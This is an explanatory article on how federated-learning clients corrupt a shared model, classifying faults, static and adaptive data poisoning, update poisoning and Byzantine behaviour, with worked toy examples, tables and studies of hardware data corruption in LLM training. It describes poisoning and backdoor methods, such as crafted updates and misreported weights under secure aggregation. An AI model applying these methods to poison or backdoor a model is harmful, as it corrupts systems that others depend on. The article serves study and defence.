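# Kinds of corruption in federated learning: faults, static and adaptive data poisoning, and update poisoning

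## How does federated learning work, and why can one client damage the model?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without collecting the data in one place. These parties, called clients, may be phones or organisations such as hospitals and banks. A central server sends the current model to some clients, each client adjusts its copy using its own data, and the server merges the adjusted copies into a new model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) lists uses in Google's and Apple's phone keyboards, in drug discovery and in detecting money laundering.

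The server relies on calculations it did not perform. A client may return a wrong result because a sensor is broken or a chip miscalculates. Someone may also tamper with the client's data before training, keep changing it during training, or skip the training and send made-up numbers. In all these cases the client is corrupted, meaning that its contribution differs from what honest training on its true data would have produced. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that send corrupted updates among the practical problems of a deployed system, but did not address them.

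### One round of training

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, of which there may be millions. Training means finding parameters that make the loss small. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model predicts a set of examples; for a keyboard that suggests the next word, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that the user went on to type. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent therefore moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction. One such move on a client's own data is a local step:

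w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w; b)

Here w is the parameters, b is a small batch of the client's examples, ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ is its gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1, a parameter of 2.0 whose gradient entry is 3 becomes 2.0 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round of training into five stages. First, the server picks some of the eligible clients; a phone, for example, may be eligible only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The server then sends them a training program and the global model, which is the current set of shared parameters. Each client runs the program on its own data. The server collects the clients' results in combined form. Finally, it uses the combined result to update the global model.

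In the standard algorithm, federated averaging, each client takes several local steps before it replies, and the server combines the replies by a weighted mean. Suppose m clients take part, and write Δₖ for the difference between client k's parameters after local training and the global model it received. This difference is the client's update. The new global model is

w_new = w + (p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + … + pₘΔₘ) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ)

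where pₖ is the weight of client k, commonly the number of examples it holds. Take three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples, whose local training changed some parameter by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1. The weighted mean is (40 + 60 − 60) / 1,000, so the global parameter rises by 0.04. Clients may equally well return their new parameters instead of the differences. Since all of them started from the same w, the result is the same.

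Clients take several local steps before sending an update because phones have fairly fast processors but slow, intermittent connections. McMahan and colleagues found that federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a method in which the server averages gradients after every step. However, the extra local steps make updates harder to check, because each update combines many steps that the server never saw.

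### Why one bad update is enough

In a simple example, five clients of equal weight train a model with a single parameter. Honest training gives the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The table shows how the mean and the median (the middle value when the numbers are sorted) change as bad values replace honest ones.

| Values returned | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10 | 10 |
| **1,000**, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 208.4 | 11 |
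| **1,000,000**, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 200,008.4 | 11 |
| **1,000**, **1,000**, 10, 11, 12 | 406.6 | 12 |
| **1,000**, **1,000**, **1,000**, 11, 12 | 604.6 | 1,000 |

One bad value can move the mean as far as its sender likes. The median moves only from 10 to 11, however large the bad value is. Bad values can move the median without limit only when they are in the majority.

A client can also steer the mean precisely. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single client can force any weighted combination of updates to equal any result U, provided that its own weight is not zero. The proof takes one line. With weights λ₁ to λₙ and updates V₁ to Vₙ, the last client sends

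Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and everything except U cancels. In the example, a client that faces the values 9, 10, 11 and 12 and wants a mean of 0 sends −42. Hitting an exact target this way requires knowledge of the other clients' updates, which Blanchard and colleagues grant to the attacker as a worst case. Simple wrecking requires no such knowledge, since any sufficiently large number will do.

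Adding honest clients reduces a bad update's weight in the average but doesn't limit its size. With 1,000 equally weighted clients, an attacker can shift the mean by 1 by sending a value that is off by 1,000, and plain averaging does nothing to prevent this. The theorem, however, applies to clients that can send any update. A client that trains honestly on false data can send only the update that the training program produces from that data. How much this weakens an attacker is a separate question.

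A robust aggregation rule combines updates so that a minority of extreme updates cannot move the result arbitrarily far. The median of single numbers is robust because, as Blanchard and colleagues observe, it always lies between values sent by honest clients, as long as those clients are the majority. Real updates are long lists of numbers, and the median can be extended to lists in several ways. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses one of these extensions, the geometric median, which tolerates arbitrary corruption of less than half the total weight. Robust rules limit the damage but don't eliminate it. In the table, two bad values still move the median from 10 to 12.

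### What the server cannot see

An operator who trains a model in a data centre can inspect the data for bad examples. In federated learning the examples stay on the client, so most of the usual remedies fail. Methods that filter out poisoned examples need access to the examples, or at least to a clean sample that resembles them. Even an accidental programming error is hard to find. Avent and colleagues describe a client whose software inverts the pixels of its images, an error the server cannot detect directly.

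The server could still examine the updates, but updates reveal information about the data. McMahan and colleagues point out that in a simple language model that only registers which words occur, the non-zero entries of the gradient correspond exactly to the words the user has typed. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a weakness of the first generation of systems, in which a dishonest or compromised operator could infer private details about senders from their individual updates.

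Secure aggregation closes that gap with a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum or average of the updates and no other information about any one of them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes a version in which every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 5, 7 and 9, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so that 100 becomes 0. A and B agree on the mask 30, A and C on 12, and B and C on 45.

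- A sends 5 + 30 + 12 = 47.
- B sends 7 − 30 + 45 = 22.
- C sends 9 − 12 − 45 = −48, which wraps round to 52.

The server adds 47, 22 and 52 to get 121, which wraps round to 21, the true sum of 5, 7 and 9. Each message alone looks like a random number. If a client drops out halfway, its masks no longer cancel, so the clients also exchange encrypted fragments of their secrets, which the others can use to repair the sum. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the protocol still works when up to a third of the devices drop out, and it less than doubles the amount of communication. Daly and colleagues report that Google has applied secure aggregation to Gboard's language models with thousands of clients per round.

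Secure aggregation also hides corrupted clients. Because the server never receives clients' contributions individually, it cannot trace a bad one to its sender or take a median of them. Avent and colleagues add that these protocols cannot ensure that a client's input is well formed, so absurd values can enter the sum. Robust rules can still work under secure aggregation if they use a series of ordinary averages, as Pillutla and colleagues do to approximate the geometric median.

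Google's newest system departs from the rule that data never leave the device. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes phones that upload encrypted data under a policy restricting which programs may process the data. Those programs run in trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of the server's hardware. Because of the policy, the operator still cannot inspect the data freely. The system already trains Gboard models.

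### Honest clients that look wrong

Even a server that saw every update would have to deal with heterogeneity, meaning that honest clients hold different kinds of data. People write in different languages and on different subjects, and some type much more than others. The mixture of clients also changes with the time of day because, as McMahan and colleagues note, speakers of American and British English tend to plug in their phones at different times.

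Now suppose the five clients are hospitals. Four general hospitals return 9, 10, 11 and 12, and a children's hospital, whose patients are different, returns 40. The mean of 16.4 is the correct average of five honest results, while the median of 11 gives the children's hospital almost no influence. A robust rule treats this client exactly as it would treat an attacker who sent 40. Wang and colleagues list the difficulty of telling "a client with unique data" from a clever attacker among the main obstacles to robust federated learning. An attacker who knows roughly what honest updates look like can also hide a harmful update by giving it a similar size and spread.

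How much one client matters depends on the setting. Cross-device training uses phones or other personal devices. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 in each round and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A given phone will probably take part once or never, and the server keeps no record of it between rounds. Cross-silo training joins between two and about a hundred organisations, most of which take part in every round under a known identity. One hospital out of ten may hold a tenth of the weight throughout training. Avent and colleagues therefore judge that an adversary with a single client could have enormous impact in cross-silo training but may be insignificant among phones. Their judgement fits attackers who keep their updates inconspicuous. If the server takes an unprotected mean, one phone with a huge update can still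 ruin the round it joins, although later rounds of honest training may repair the harm.

### What attackers want, and where corruption enters

An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack causes errors the attacker has chosen, such as classifying green cars as birds, and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. A backdoor causes errors only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small mark the attacker has added to a picture. Usage varies, and Avent and colleagues treat "targeted attack" and "backdoor attack" as synonyms.

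Operators usually test a finished model on clients that took no part in training, then release it in stages. A model wrecked by one gigantic update should fail these tests, so the operator loses a training run. A backdoored model may well pass, though, because it keeps its average accuracy.

Corruption, deliberate or accidental, can enter a round at five points.

| Point of entry | Accident | Attack |
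|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A faulty camera records distorted images | Someone shows the camera misleading scenes |
| Stored data | A user marks a good recommendation as irrelevant by mistake | Someone changes the labels on stored pictures |
| Local computation | A software bug inverts pixels, or a chip miscalculates | Someone replaces the training program |
| Returned update | The network distorts the message | Someone alters the update before it reaches the server |
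| Aggregation protocol | A client breaks off before its masks cancel | Someone applies false masks on purpose |

Corruption at any of the first four points produces a wrong update that is then aggregated as usual, and a robust rule can limit its effect whatever the cause. Pillutla and colleagues assume, however, that even corrupted clients follow the aggregation protocol faithfully, because no rule built from repeated secure averages can withstand a client that also behaves arbitrarily during aggregation.

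## Which capabilities separate one kind of corruption from another?

Pillutla and colleagues sort corruption by what an adversary must be able to do on a client. They distinguish faults, which need no adversary, from four kinds of attack: static data poisoning, adaptive data poisoning, update poisoning, and Byzantine behaviour, in which a client also deviates from the aggregation protocol. The point at which corruption enters a round is only a rough guide to the harm it can do. For example, two attackers may both change the pictures stored on a phone, but one who can read the current global model and fit the pictures to it is stronger than one who cannot.

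### The formal model

Pillutla and colleagues write honest local training as a function Φ. An honest client k returns

Φ(w, H; Dₖ)

Here w is the global model, H is any other information from the server, such as the learning rate, and Dₖ is the distribution of the client's examples. Φ is the same for every honest client, so honest clients that receive the same w and H differ only in their data. In federated averaging, Φ is a fixed number of local steps on examples drawn independently from Dₖ.

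A corrupted client returns

Ψ(k, w, H, Dₖ, D, S)

where Ψ may be any function that produces a list of numbers of the right length. The server does not know which clients do this. The inputs of Ψ describe a very well-informed adversary: D stands for the data distributions of all clients, and S for the state of the server. In the 2022 journal version of the paper, Pillutla and colleagues also let a corrupted client's update depend on the honest clients' updates. Hardly any real attacker would know so much. The assumption is useful for judging defences, though, because a defence that holds against this adversary also holds against anyone who knows less.

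Each kind of poisoning corresponds to a different choice of Ψ:

- In static data poisoning, Ψ equals Φ(w, H; D′ₖ). The adversary replaces Dₖ by D′ₖ before training starts, and D′ₖ then stays fixed.
- In adaptive data poisoning, Ψ equals Φ(w, H; D″ₖ(w)). The adversary chooses the data anew in each round, depending on the current model w.
- In update poisoning, Ψ can be anything.

Both formulas for data poisoning still contain Φ because the client runs the genuine training program on false data, whereas an update poisoner doesn't have to run the program.

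The experiments in the same paper include an example of each extreme. For static data poisoning, Pillutla and colleagues turned the corrupted clients' images of handwritten characters into negatives and left the labels alone. For update poisoning, the corrupted clients returned parameters that made the round's weighted mean the negative of what it would otherwise have been. Calculating those parameters requires everyone else's updates.

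The model has one more ingredient, the corruption level ρ, which is the corrupted clients' share of the total weight:

ρ = (sum of pₖ over corrupted clients) / (sum of pₖ over all clients)

As before, pₖ is the weight of client k. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples and the largest is corrupted, then ρ is 0.6, although only one client in three is corrupted.

The corruption level describes the whole population, and a single round can look much worse. Suppose that a tenth of a large population of equally weighted phones is corrupted and the server draws ten phones per round. In about one round in 600, at least half of the ten will be corrupted, so over 1,000 rounds this will probably happen at least once. Larger rounds make such bad luck rare. Pillutla and colleagues show that the corrupted share stays at or below θ in all T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each round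 has at least

m = ln(T/δ) / (2(θ − ρ)²)

clients. With ρ = 0.1, θ = 0.49, T = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 38.

### What each kind requires

The classification rests on four capabilities that an adversary may have on a client:

- Data write means replacing the client's data with any other data.
- Model read means seeing the global model that the server has sent and choosing the data accordingly.
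- Model write means running any code in place of local training, and so returning any update.
- Aggregation access means behaving arbitrarily while the server and the clients compute the combined result.

The table follows the one by Pillutla and colleagues, with the formulas added. The last column shows whether they consider their own defence, the geometric median, applicable.

| Kind of corruption | Update returned | Data write | Model read | Model write | Aggregation access | Geometric median applicable |
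|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adversarial fault | Any Ψ | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Static data poisoning | Φ(w, H; D′ₖ) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Adaptive data poisoning | Φ(w, H; D″ₖ(w)) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Update poisoning | Any Ψ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Protocol-level Byzantine behaviour | Any Ψ, plus any message during aggregation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

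The row for faults contains only "no" because the four columns list what an adversary needs, and a fault has no adversary. The effect can still be severe, since a fault can lead to any update that an attacker could send, although nobody chose that update for the harm it does. For example, a sensor that was already stuck before training produces the same updates as a static poisoner who stored the same false readings. A chip that miscalculates the last step of training may return a number that no data could have produced.

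A static poisoner needs only data write. They can relabel stored pictures or hold misleading scenes in front of a camera without touching the training software. The "no" under model read means that they choose the false data without seeing any of the models the server later sends.

An adaptive poisoner also needs model read. The server sends the global model to every client that trains, so the model is already on the device, but the attacker must be able to read it. The "no" under model write means that the attacker can read the model and swap the data but cannot alter the training program. This is a narrow case, since a person with full control of a phone would have all three capabilities. It fits a device that protects the program against changes but leaves the data and the model exposed.

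The three "yes" entries for update poisoning make sense as an upper limit, because anyone who can replace the training program can usually also read what the program receives and change the data it trains on. The attack doesn't always need all three capabilities. For example, a client that returns random numbers needs no false data and no knowledge of the model.

Aggregation access matters because, under secure aggregation, the server approximates the geometric median by taking several secure averages in a row. Before each one, every client computes its own weight from the distance between its update and the current estimate. Pillutla and colleagues assume that even corrupted clients compute this weight correctly and keep the same update throughout. A client with aggregation access could follow the protocol until the last average and then submit anything. The last average is an ordinary weighted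 mean, and Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single client can move such a mean anywhere.

The attacks are nested. Static data poisoning is the special case of adaptive data poisoning in which D″ₖ(w) is the same for every w. Adaptive data poisoning is the special case of update poisoning in which the update is the output of Φ on some data. Update poisoning is the special case of protocol-level Byzantine behaviour in which the client follows the aggregation protocol. A guarantee against update poisoning therefore covers both kinds of data poisoning, and it also covers faults because it holds for every Ψ. However, a defence that stops static poisoning may not stop adaptive poisoning.

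The table does not fully cover two cases. The first is an attacker who changes the data every round without looking at the model, for instance at random. Only the general definition of update poisoning covers this attack, which is not static because the data change and not adaptive because they do not depend on w. The second is a fault during aggregation, as when a bug makes a client compute its weight wrongly. The "yes" in the last column can therefore hold only for faults that leave the aggregation protocol intact.

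### Ten clients and one number

A small example shows how much each capability matters. Ten equally weighted clients train a model with a single parameter w. Client k holds one label yₖ, and the training program accepts only labels between −1 and 1. The client's loss is ½(w − yₖ)², so its gradient is w − yₖ. In each round, every client returns its gradient, and the server moves w a small step against the mean of the ten. w settles where the gradients sum to zero, which is at the average label. Nine honest clients hold the label 0.5. Client ten has a tenth of the weight, so ρ is 0.1 when it is corrupted.

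If client ten is honest and also holds 0.5, the model settles at 0.5. If its sensor is stuck at 0, the model settles at (9 × 0.5 + 0) / 10 = 0.45.

A static poisoner who wants the lowest possible result stores the label −1, and the model settles at (4.5 − 1) / 10 = 0.35. The label 1 would give 0.55. To get a value in between, such as 0.4, the poisoner has to store −0.5, and must know that the other nine labels add up to 4.5 to calculate this.

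An adaptive poisoner can reach 0.4 without this knowledge. When w is above 0.4, client ten uses the label −1, which draws the model down towards 0.35. When w is below 0.4, it uses the label 1, which draws the model up towards 0.55. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model ends up hovering within 0.015 of 0.4. The same method works for any target between 0.35 and 0.55. In this example, reading the model makes the attacker more accurate but doesn't let it reach targets outside that range, because the limits on labels are the same as before.

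An update poisoner can move the model much further than a data poisoner can. Suppose client ten ignores its data and returns the gradient 49.5 in every round. The nine honest gradients add up to 9(w − 0.5), so all ten gradients sum to zero at w = −5. A data poisoner cannot hold the model there, because at w = −5 any permitted label gives client ten a gradient between −6 and −4, which would help the honest clients push the model back up.

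Aggregation access would hardly help an update poisoner if the server took the mean, because the poisoner can already put the result anywhere. The access becomes valuable when the server uses a robust rule, such as the median of the ten gradients. Nine of the gradients equal w − 0.5, so the median is w − 0.5 whatever client ten returns, and the model settles at 0.5. That holds as long as the server computes the median itself. If the clients compute a robust result jointly and supply their own weights, client ten can lie about its weight. For example, if nine clients report 0.5 at weight 1 and the tenth reports −1 at a claimed weight of 1,000, the weighted average is about −0.99.

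| Client ten | What it does | Result with the mean | Result with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Uses its true label, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Faulty sensor | Uses the label 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Static data poisoner | Stores the label −1 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Adaptive data poisoner | Switches between −1 and 1 | Any target from 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Update poisoner | Returns the gradient 49.5 | −5 | 0.5 |

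The example makes the median look more robust than it is, because the nine honest clients agree perfectly. If they instead hold the labels 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, a static poisoner with the label −1 moves the median result from 0.5 to 0.45. An update poisoner that sends an enormous gradient also moves it to 0.45 and no lower. Disagreement among honest clients therefore lets an attacker shift the median result, but here an attacker who can send any update can shift it no further than one who can only choose a label.

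The data poisoner's weakness under the mean also depends on the assumed limit on labels. Without that limit, a static poisoner could store the label −54.5, and the model would settle at (4.5 − 54.5) / 10 = −5, the same value the update poisoner reached. Data poisoning is by definition a narrower capability than update poisoning, but how much weaker it is in practice depends on which data the program accepts and how the model turns data into gradients.

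### Other classifications

Many authors use a simpler division into data poisoning and model poisoning (called update poisoning here). *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) defines a data poisoner as someone who can modify the training data of one or more clients, and a model poisoner as someone who directly modifies the parameters a client sends. It does not divide data poisoning by whether the attacker can see the model, partly because it assumes that anyone who owns a client has full access to the global model, the locally trained model and the client's data. On that assumption, every data poisoner could adapt, and static poisoners are those who choose not to.

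The two-way split works less well for mixed attacks. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe an attacker who first behaves like an honest client while training a generator, a second model that imitates other clients' typical examples. The attacker then turns the imitations into poisoned examples, trains on them, and scales up the resulting update before sending it. They list this attack under data poisoning because of the false examples. Under the capability test it is update poisoning, because an honest client would never scale up its update. The distinction matters in practice because a safeguard that forces clients to run the genuine training program would stop the scaling but leave the poisoned examples in place.

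The same survey uses "static" and "adaptive" differently from Pillutla and colleagues. In the survey, a static attack is a backdoor whose trigger stays the same over time, and an adaptive attack is one that continues over many rounds rather than happening once. An attacker who stores the same false labels throughout training would be static for Pillutla and colleagues but adaptive in the survey's sense, because the poisoning continues over many rounds.

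*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes an adversary by several independent properties, including the means of attack, how well the attacker can inspect the model, whether attackers collude, how often they take part, and whether they can change the attack during training. It also includes an intermediate level of access to the model, in which someone whose phone took part in an earlier round has an outdated copy. This case matters for phones because a phone that trains only once receives one version of the model, so its owner has a single chance to adapt the data to it. An attacker who follows the model from round to round needs either many phones or a place in cross-silo training.

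*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out a broader taxonomy for machine learning in general. According to the OECD's catalogue entry, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), the taxonomy covers the stages of a model's life cycle and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. In a presentation of the work, Vassilev names four capabilities: control over the training set, control over the model, control over the source code, and query access.

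Control over the training set corresponds to data write, and control over the model comes closest to model write. Query access is weaker than model read, because the attacker can query the model but cannot see its parameters. Control over the source code has no counterpart in the table above. In federated learning the server sends the training program to the clients, so anyone who tampers with it at its origin could corrupt all of them at once. The corruption level would then be 1, and no aggregation rule could help. None of these four capabilities corresponds to aggregation access, which exists only where clients help compute the aggregate.

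The chain of capabilities is the most useful of these schemes for choosing an aggregation rule, because a guarantee against one kind of corruption also holds for every kind it contains. The other schemes separately list the properties needed to judge how likely an attack is or what it would achieve.

### What the four capabilities leave open

The most obvious omission from this classification is the attacker's goal. Shuffled labels that ruin the whole model and a few pictures with a hidden trigger are both static data poisoning, and both fit the formula Φ(w, H; D′ₖ). Wang and colleagues likewise discuss an adversary's goals separately from the choice between data and model poisoning. Some corrupted clients don't want to harm the model. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe free riders, who send random updates to get the reward for taking part without doing the training. A free rider needs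 model write and so counts as an update poisoner, although the damage is a by-product.

The columns also omit knowledge of other clients' data, which can take the place of reading the model. In the example, a static poisoner who knew the other labels could hit the target of 0.4 as accurately as an adaptive poisoner who did not. Similarly, an update poisoner must know the honest clients' data to work out that sending 49.5 moves the model to −5, but one who watches the model could instead correct the gradient from round to round without that knowledge.

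Collusion changes the outcome even when the capabilities and number of attackers stay the same. Suppose two of the ten clients are adaptive poisoners and the other eight hold 0.5. The first poisoner wants the model at 0.3 and the second at 0.5. Whenever the model lies between these targets, the first uses the label −1 and the second uses 1. The labels cancel and the model settles at 0.4, so neither attacker reaches its target. If they worked together, they could hold the model anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Pillutla and colleagues assume that corrupted clients do work together, which is safe for testing a defence but may overstate the danger from unrelated attackers.

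The number of clients an attacker controls enters the formal model only through ρ. It strongly affects the median, which in the example stays at 0.5 with up to four corrupted clients out of ten but can fail with five. An attacker may therefore benefit more from buying or faking additional clients than from gaining a stronger capability on one.

### Two meanings of "Byzantine"

In distributed computing, a Byzantine component is one that may behave arbitrarily, even maliciously. Researchers in federated learning disagree about where this arbitrary behaviour takes place. Blanchard and colleagues call a client Byzantine if it may send any vector as its update, which is update poisoning, and Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues define Byzantine attacks the same way in their threat model. Pillutla and colleagues use the word only for a client that may behave arbitrarily both in local training and during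 aggregation.

The two meanings of "Byzantine" coincide when every client sends its update openly to the server, because the client sends only one message and has no further protocol in which to cheat. They differ under secure aggregation, where a client may also cheat during the aggregation itself. This explains why Blanchard and colleagues could present a Byzantine-tolerant method while Pillutla and colleagues call Byzantine robustness impossible for any rule that consists of secure averages. The two claims concern different adversaries, so both can be true. Using "update poisoning" for arbitrary updates and "protocol-level Byzantine behaviour" for cheating that extends to aggregation removes the ambiguity.

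Some authors also use "Byzantine" more loosely. Later in their survey, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues apply it to clients that send random updates or train on randomly altered data. Random updates are a much milder test of a defence than arbitrary ones. If client ten in the example returned random gradients that averaged zero, the model would fluctuate around 0.5, whereas the chosen gradient of 49.5 takes it to −5. Withstanding random noise is therefore weak evidence that a defence is Byzantine-robust in either of the stricter senses.

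*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists Byzantine attacks, poisoning and Sybil attacks as malicious behaviours. A Sybil attacker joins the training under many false identities. These terms overlap, since "Sybil" describes how the attacker obtains clients and "poisoning" describes what those clients do. A person who registers a hundred fake phones and has each send an arbitrary update is carrying out all three.

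## What do sensor faults and hardware bugs do to training?

An honest client trains by repeating the local step w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w; b). A fault can corrupt the examples b, the learning rate η, the model w that the client starts from, or the arithmetic that produces the gradient. Which of these is wrong largely determines how big the error can get and whether later rounds correct it.

### Where faults enter

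| Fault | Example | What goes wrong in the local step |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A camera sticks on one frame, or a thermometer drifts | The inputs in b are false |
| Label | A nurse records the wrong diagnosis by mistake | The labels in b are false |
| Preprocessing | A bug inverts images or glues two words together | b is false, although the stored data are right |
| Configuration | A client uses ten times the intended learning rate | η is wrong |
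| Computation | A bit flips, a chip miscalculates or a number overflows | The gradient or the new parameters are wrong |

A stuck camera pairs the same picture with many different labels, so local training pushes the model towards the most common label, whatever the picture shows. A drifting sensor adds an error that grows over time. Random sensor noise can also bias the model. Suppose a client fits y = wx, where the true w is 2 and x has mean 0 and variance 1. If the sensor adds random noise with variance 0.25 to x, the best-fitting w is 2 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.6, and more data from the same sensor will not correct this error.

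Random label errors are often milder. Suppose 90% of a group of similar-looking pictures show dogs, the rest show wolves, and users mislabel a fifth of each. Then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the pictures are labeled "dog", so the model becomes less confident but still predicts "dog". One-sided errors can change the prediction. If 60% of the pictures show wolves, and users label 40% of the wolves as dogs but never label dogs as wolves, only 36% of the pictures are labeled "wolf", and the model learns to predict "dog".

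Computation faults can do more damage. A number too large for its format becomes infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"). Any sum that includes a NaN is NaN, so one such update turns an unprotected mean into NaN, and later rounds cannot repair the model because they start from NaN. In secure aggregation, a sum that is too large wraps around instead of becoming infinity. If it wraps at 100, the correct values 50, 40 and 30 add up to 20, so the operator has to choose a range large enough for the whole sum.

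*FRL-FI* (2022), a study of bit flips in robots that learn to navigate together, distinguishes faults in what the clients receive from faults in what the server receives. A flipped bit in one robot's reply corrupts one update, while a flipped bit in the server's copy of the model gives every robot a wrong w to start from.

A client that drops out sends no wrong update, so it is not corrupted, but its absence can still bias the model if its data are unusual. If eight clients hold the label 0.5 and two hold 0.9, the mean is 0.58, but it falls to 0.5 if those two always lose their connection. Many fault checks turn a wrong update into a missing one, which is usually less harmful.

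### One flipped bit against a biased sensor

Much AI training stores numbers in the 16-bit format bfloat16. One bit holds the sign, eight bits hold an exponent E, and seven bits hold the digits after the point in a number m between 1 and 2. The value is ±m × 2^(E − 127). The exponent bits are numbered from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest). *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that flipping exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^(2^j), provided the result is still finite. The factor is 2 for bit 0, 16 for bit 2 and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for bit 7. Flipping a bit from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor.

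In the earlier example, ten clients hold the label 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. Suppose w has reached 0.6. Every client's gradient is then 0.1, and the next round should bring w to 0.59. Since 0.1 is 1.6 × 2⁻⁴, E is 123, or 01111011 in binary.

- If bit 2 of client ten's gradient flips, the gradient becomes 1.6 and w moves to 0.575. Later rounds bring it to 0.5 as usual.
- If bit 7 flips, the gradient becomes 3.4 × 10³⁷ and w jumps to about −3.4 × 10³⁵. Even with this very simple loss, the model needs about 820 clean rounds to come back within 0.01 of 0.5. A large neural network might never come back.

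Suppose instead that client ten's sensor reads 0.1 too high, so its label is 0.6. The model settles at 0.51. No single round looks unusual, and further training doesn't help because the gradients now sum to zero at 0.51. The sensor shifts that point for as long as it stays biased, whereas a single flip doesn't move it at all.

### What faulty chips do in practice

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong result without raising an error. Two 2021 studies of ordinary processors in data centres brought the subject to prominence. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) tested hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines and found hundreds of processors with such faults. On one of them, a single core always computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it correctly computed 142 for 1.1⁵². The error made a program treat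 some files as empty, and the files went missing from a database. The machine's logs showed nothing wrong. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar rate at Google, a few bad cores per several thousand machines.

Defects like this are repeatable and depend on the data, unlike a random bit flip caused by radiation. A client with such a chip may train correctly for a long time and then fail on one particular number.

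To study the effects of real hardware defects, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, paired each of 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service with a healthy machine running identical training. Healthy machines all gave exactly the same results, so any difference came from the fault. Even on the worst machine, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's length. When the team trained models from scratch, the loss on the faulty machines looked the same as on the healthy one, but their parameters slowly drifted away from the healthy model's. One machine made no errors until step 450, after which its model drifted quickly.

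The drift did little harm in most cases. The team also fine-tuned an existing model, training it further to answer multiple-choice questions. On most faulty machines it did about as well as on the healthy one, and its answers differed from the healthy machine's no more than if the team had shuffled the training data differently. The exception was a machine on which the loss shot up near the end of training on one task, leaving a model with an accuracy of zero. Similar spikes on two other machines came early enough for training to recover.

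Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits on purpose so that they could control where and how often errors occurred. They trained models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on a single graphics processor. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. Lower exponent bits raised the loss and higher ones tended to produce NaN. The team then varied how often one harmful flip occurred during 1,000 steps of training the smallest model:

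| Share of steps with a fault | Final loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

Altenbernd and colleagues acknowledge that these rates are far higher than those in real data centres. As in the simple example, the model recovers fully from rare flips of moderate size but has no time to recover between frequent ones.

Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, in 1% of training steps, at different places in two small language models. Most faults in the forward pass, the stage in which the model computes its predictions, caused a large jump in the loss that later faded. Faults in the numbers that determine how strongly each word influences the others did the most damage by the end of training but barely moved the loss at first, so watching the loss is a poor way to find them.

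Experiments on federated learning itself are less detailed and usually simulate the fault. *Keep It Simple* (2023) gave some clients mislabelled pictures from wildlife cameras or wrong learning rates, and concluded that federated averaging tolerated such faults better than expected. *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026) simulated a robot with a broken motor by replacing its actions with random ones while it kept sending updates. Weighting each robot by the reward it earned worked better than plain federated averaging, and the paper's own weighting rule did best, with a 75.6% success rate. Neither experiment tested the extreme values that an overflow or a flipped high exponent bit can produce.

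### Faults that many devices share

Independent errors tend to cancel when averaged. If 1,000 phones each have a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.003. But if all of them run software that adds 0.1, the average is wrong by 0.1 no matter how many phones take part.

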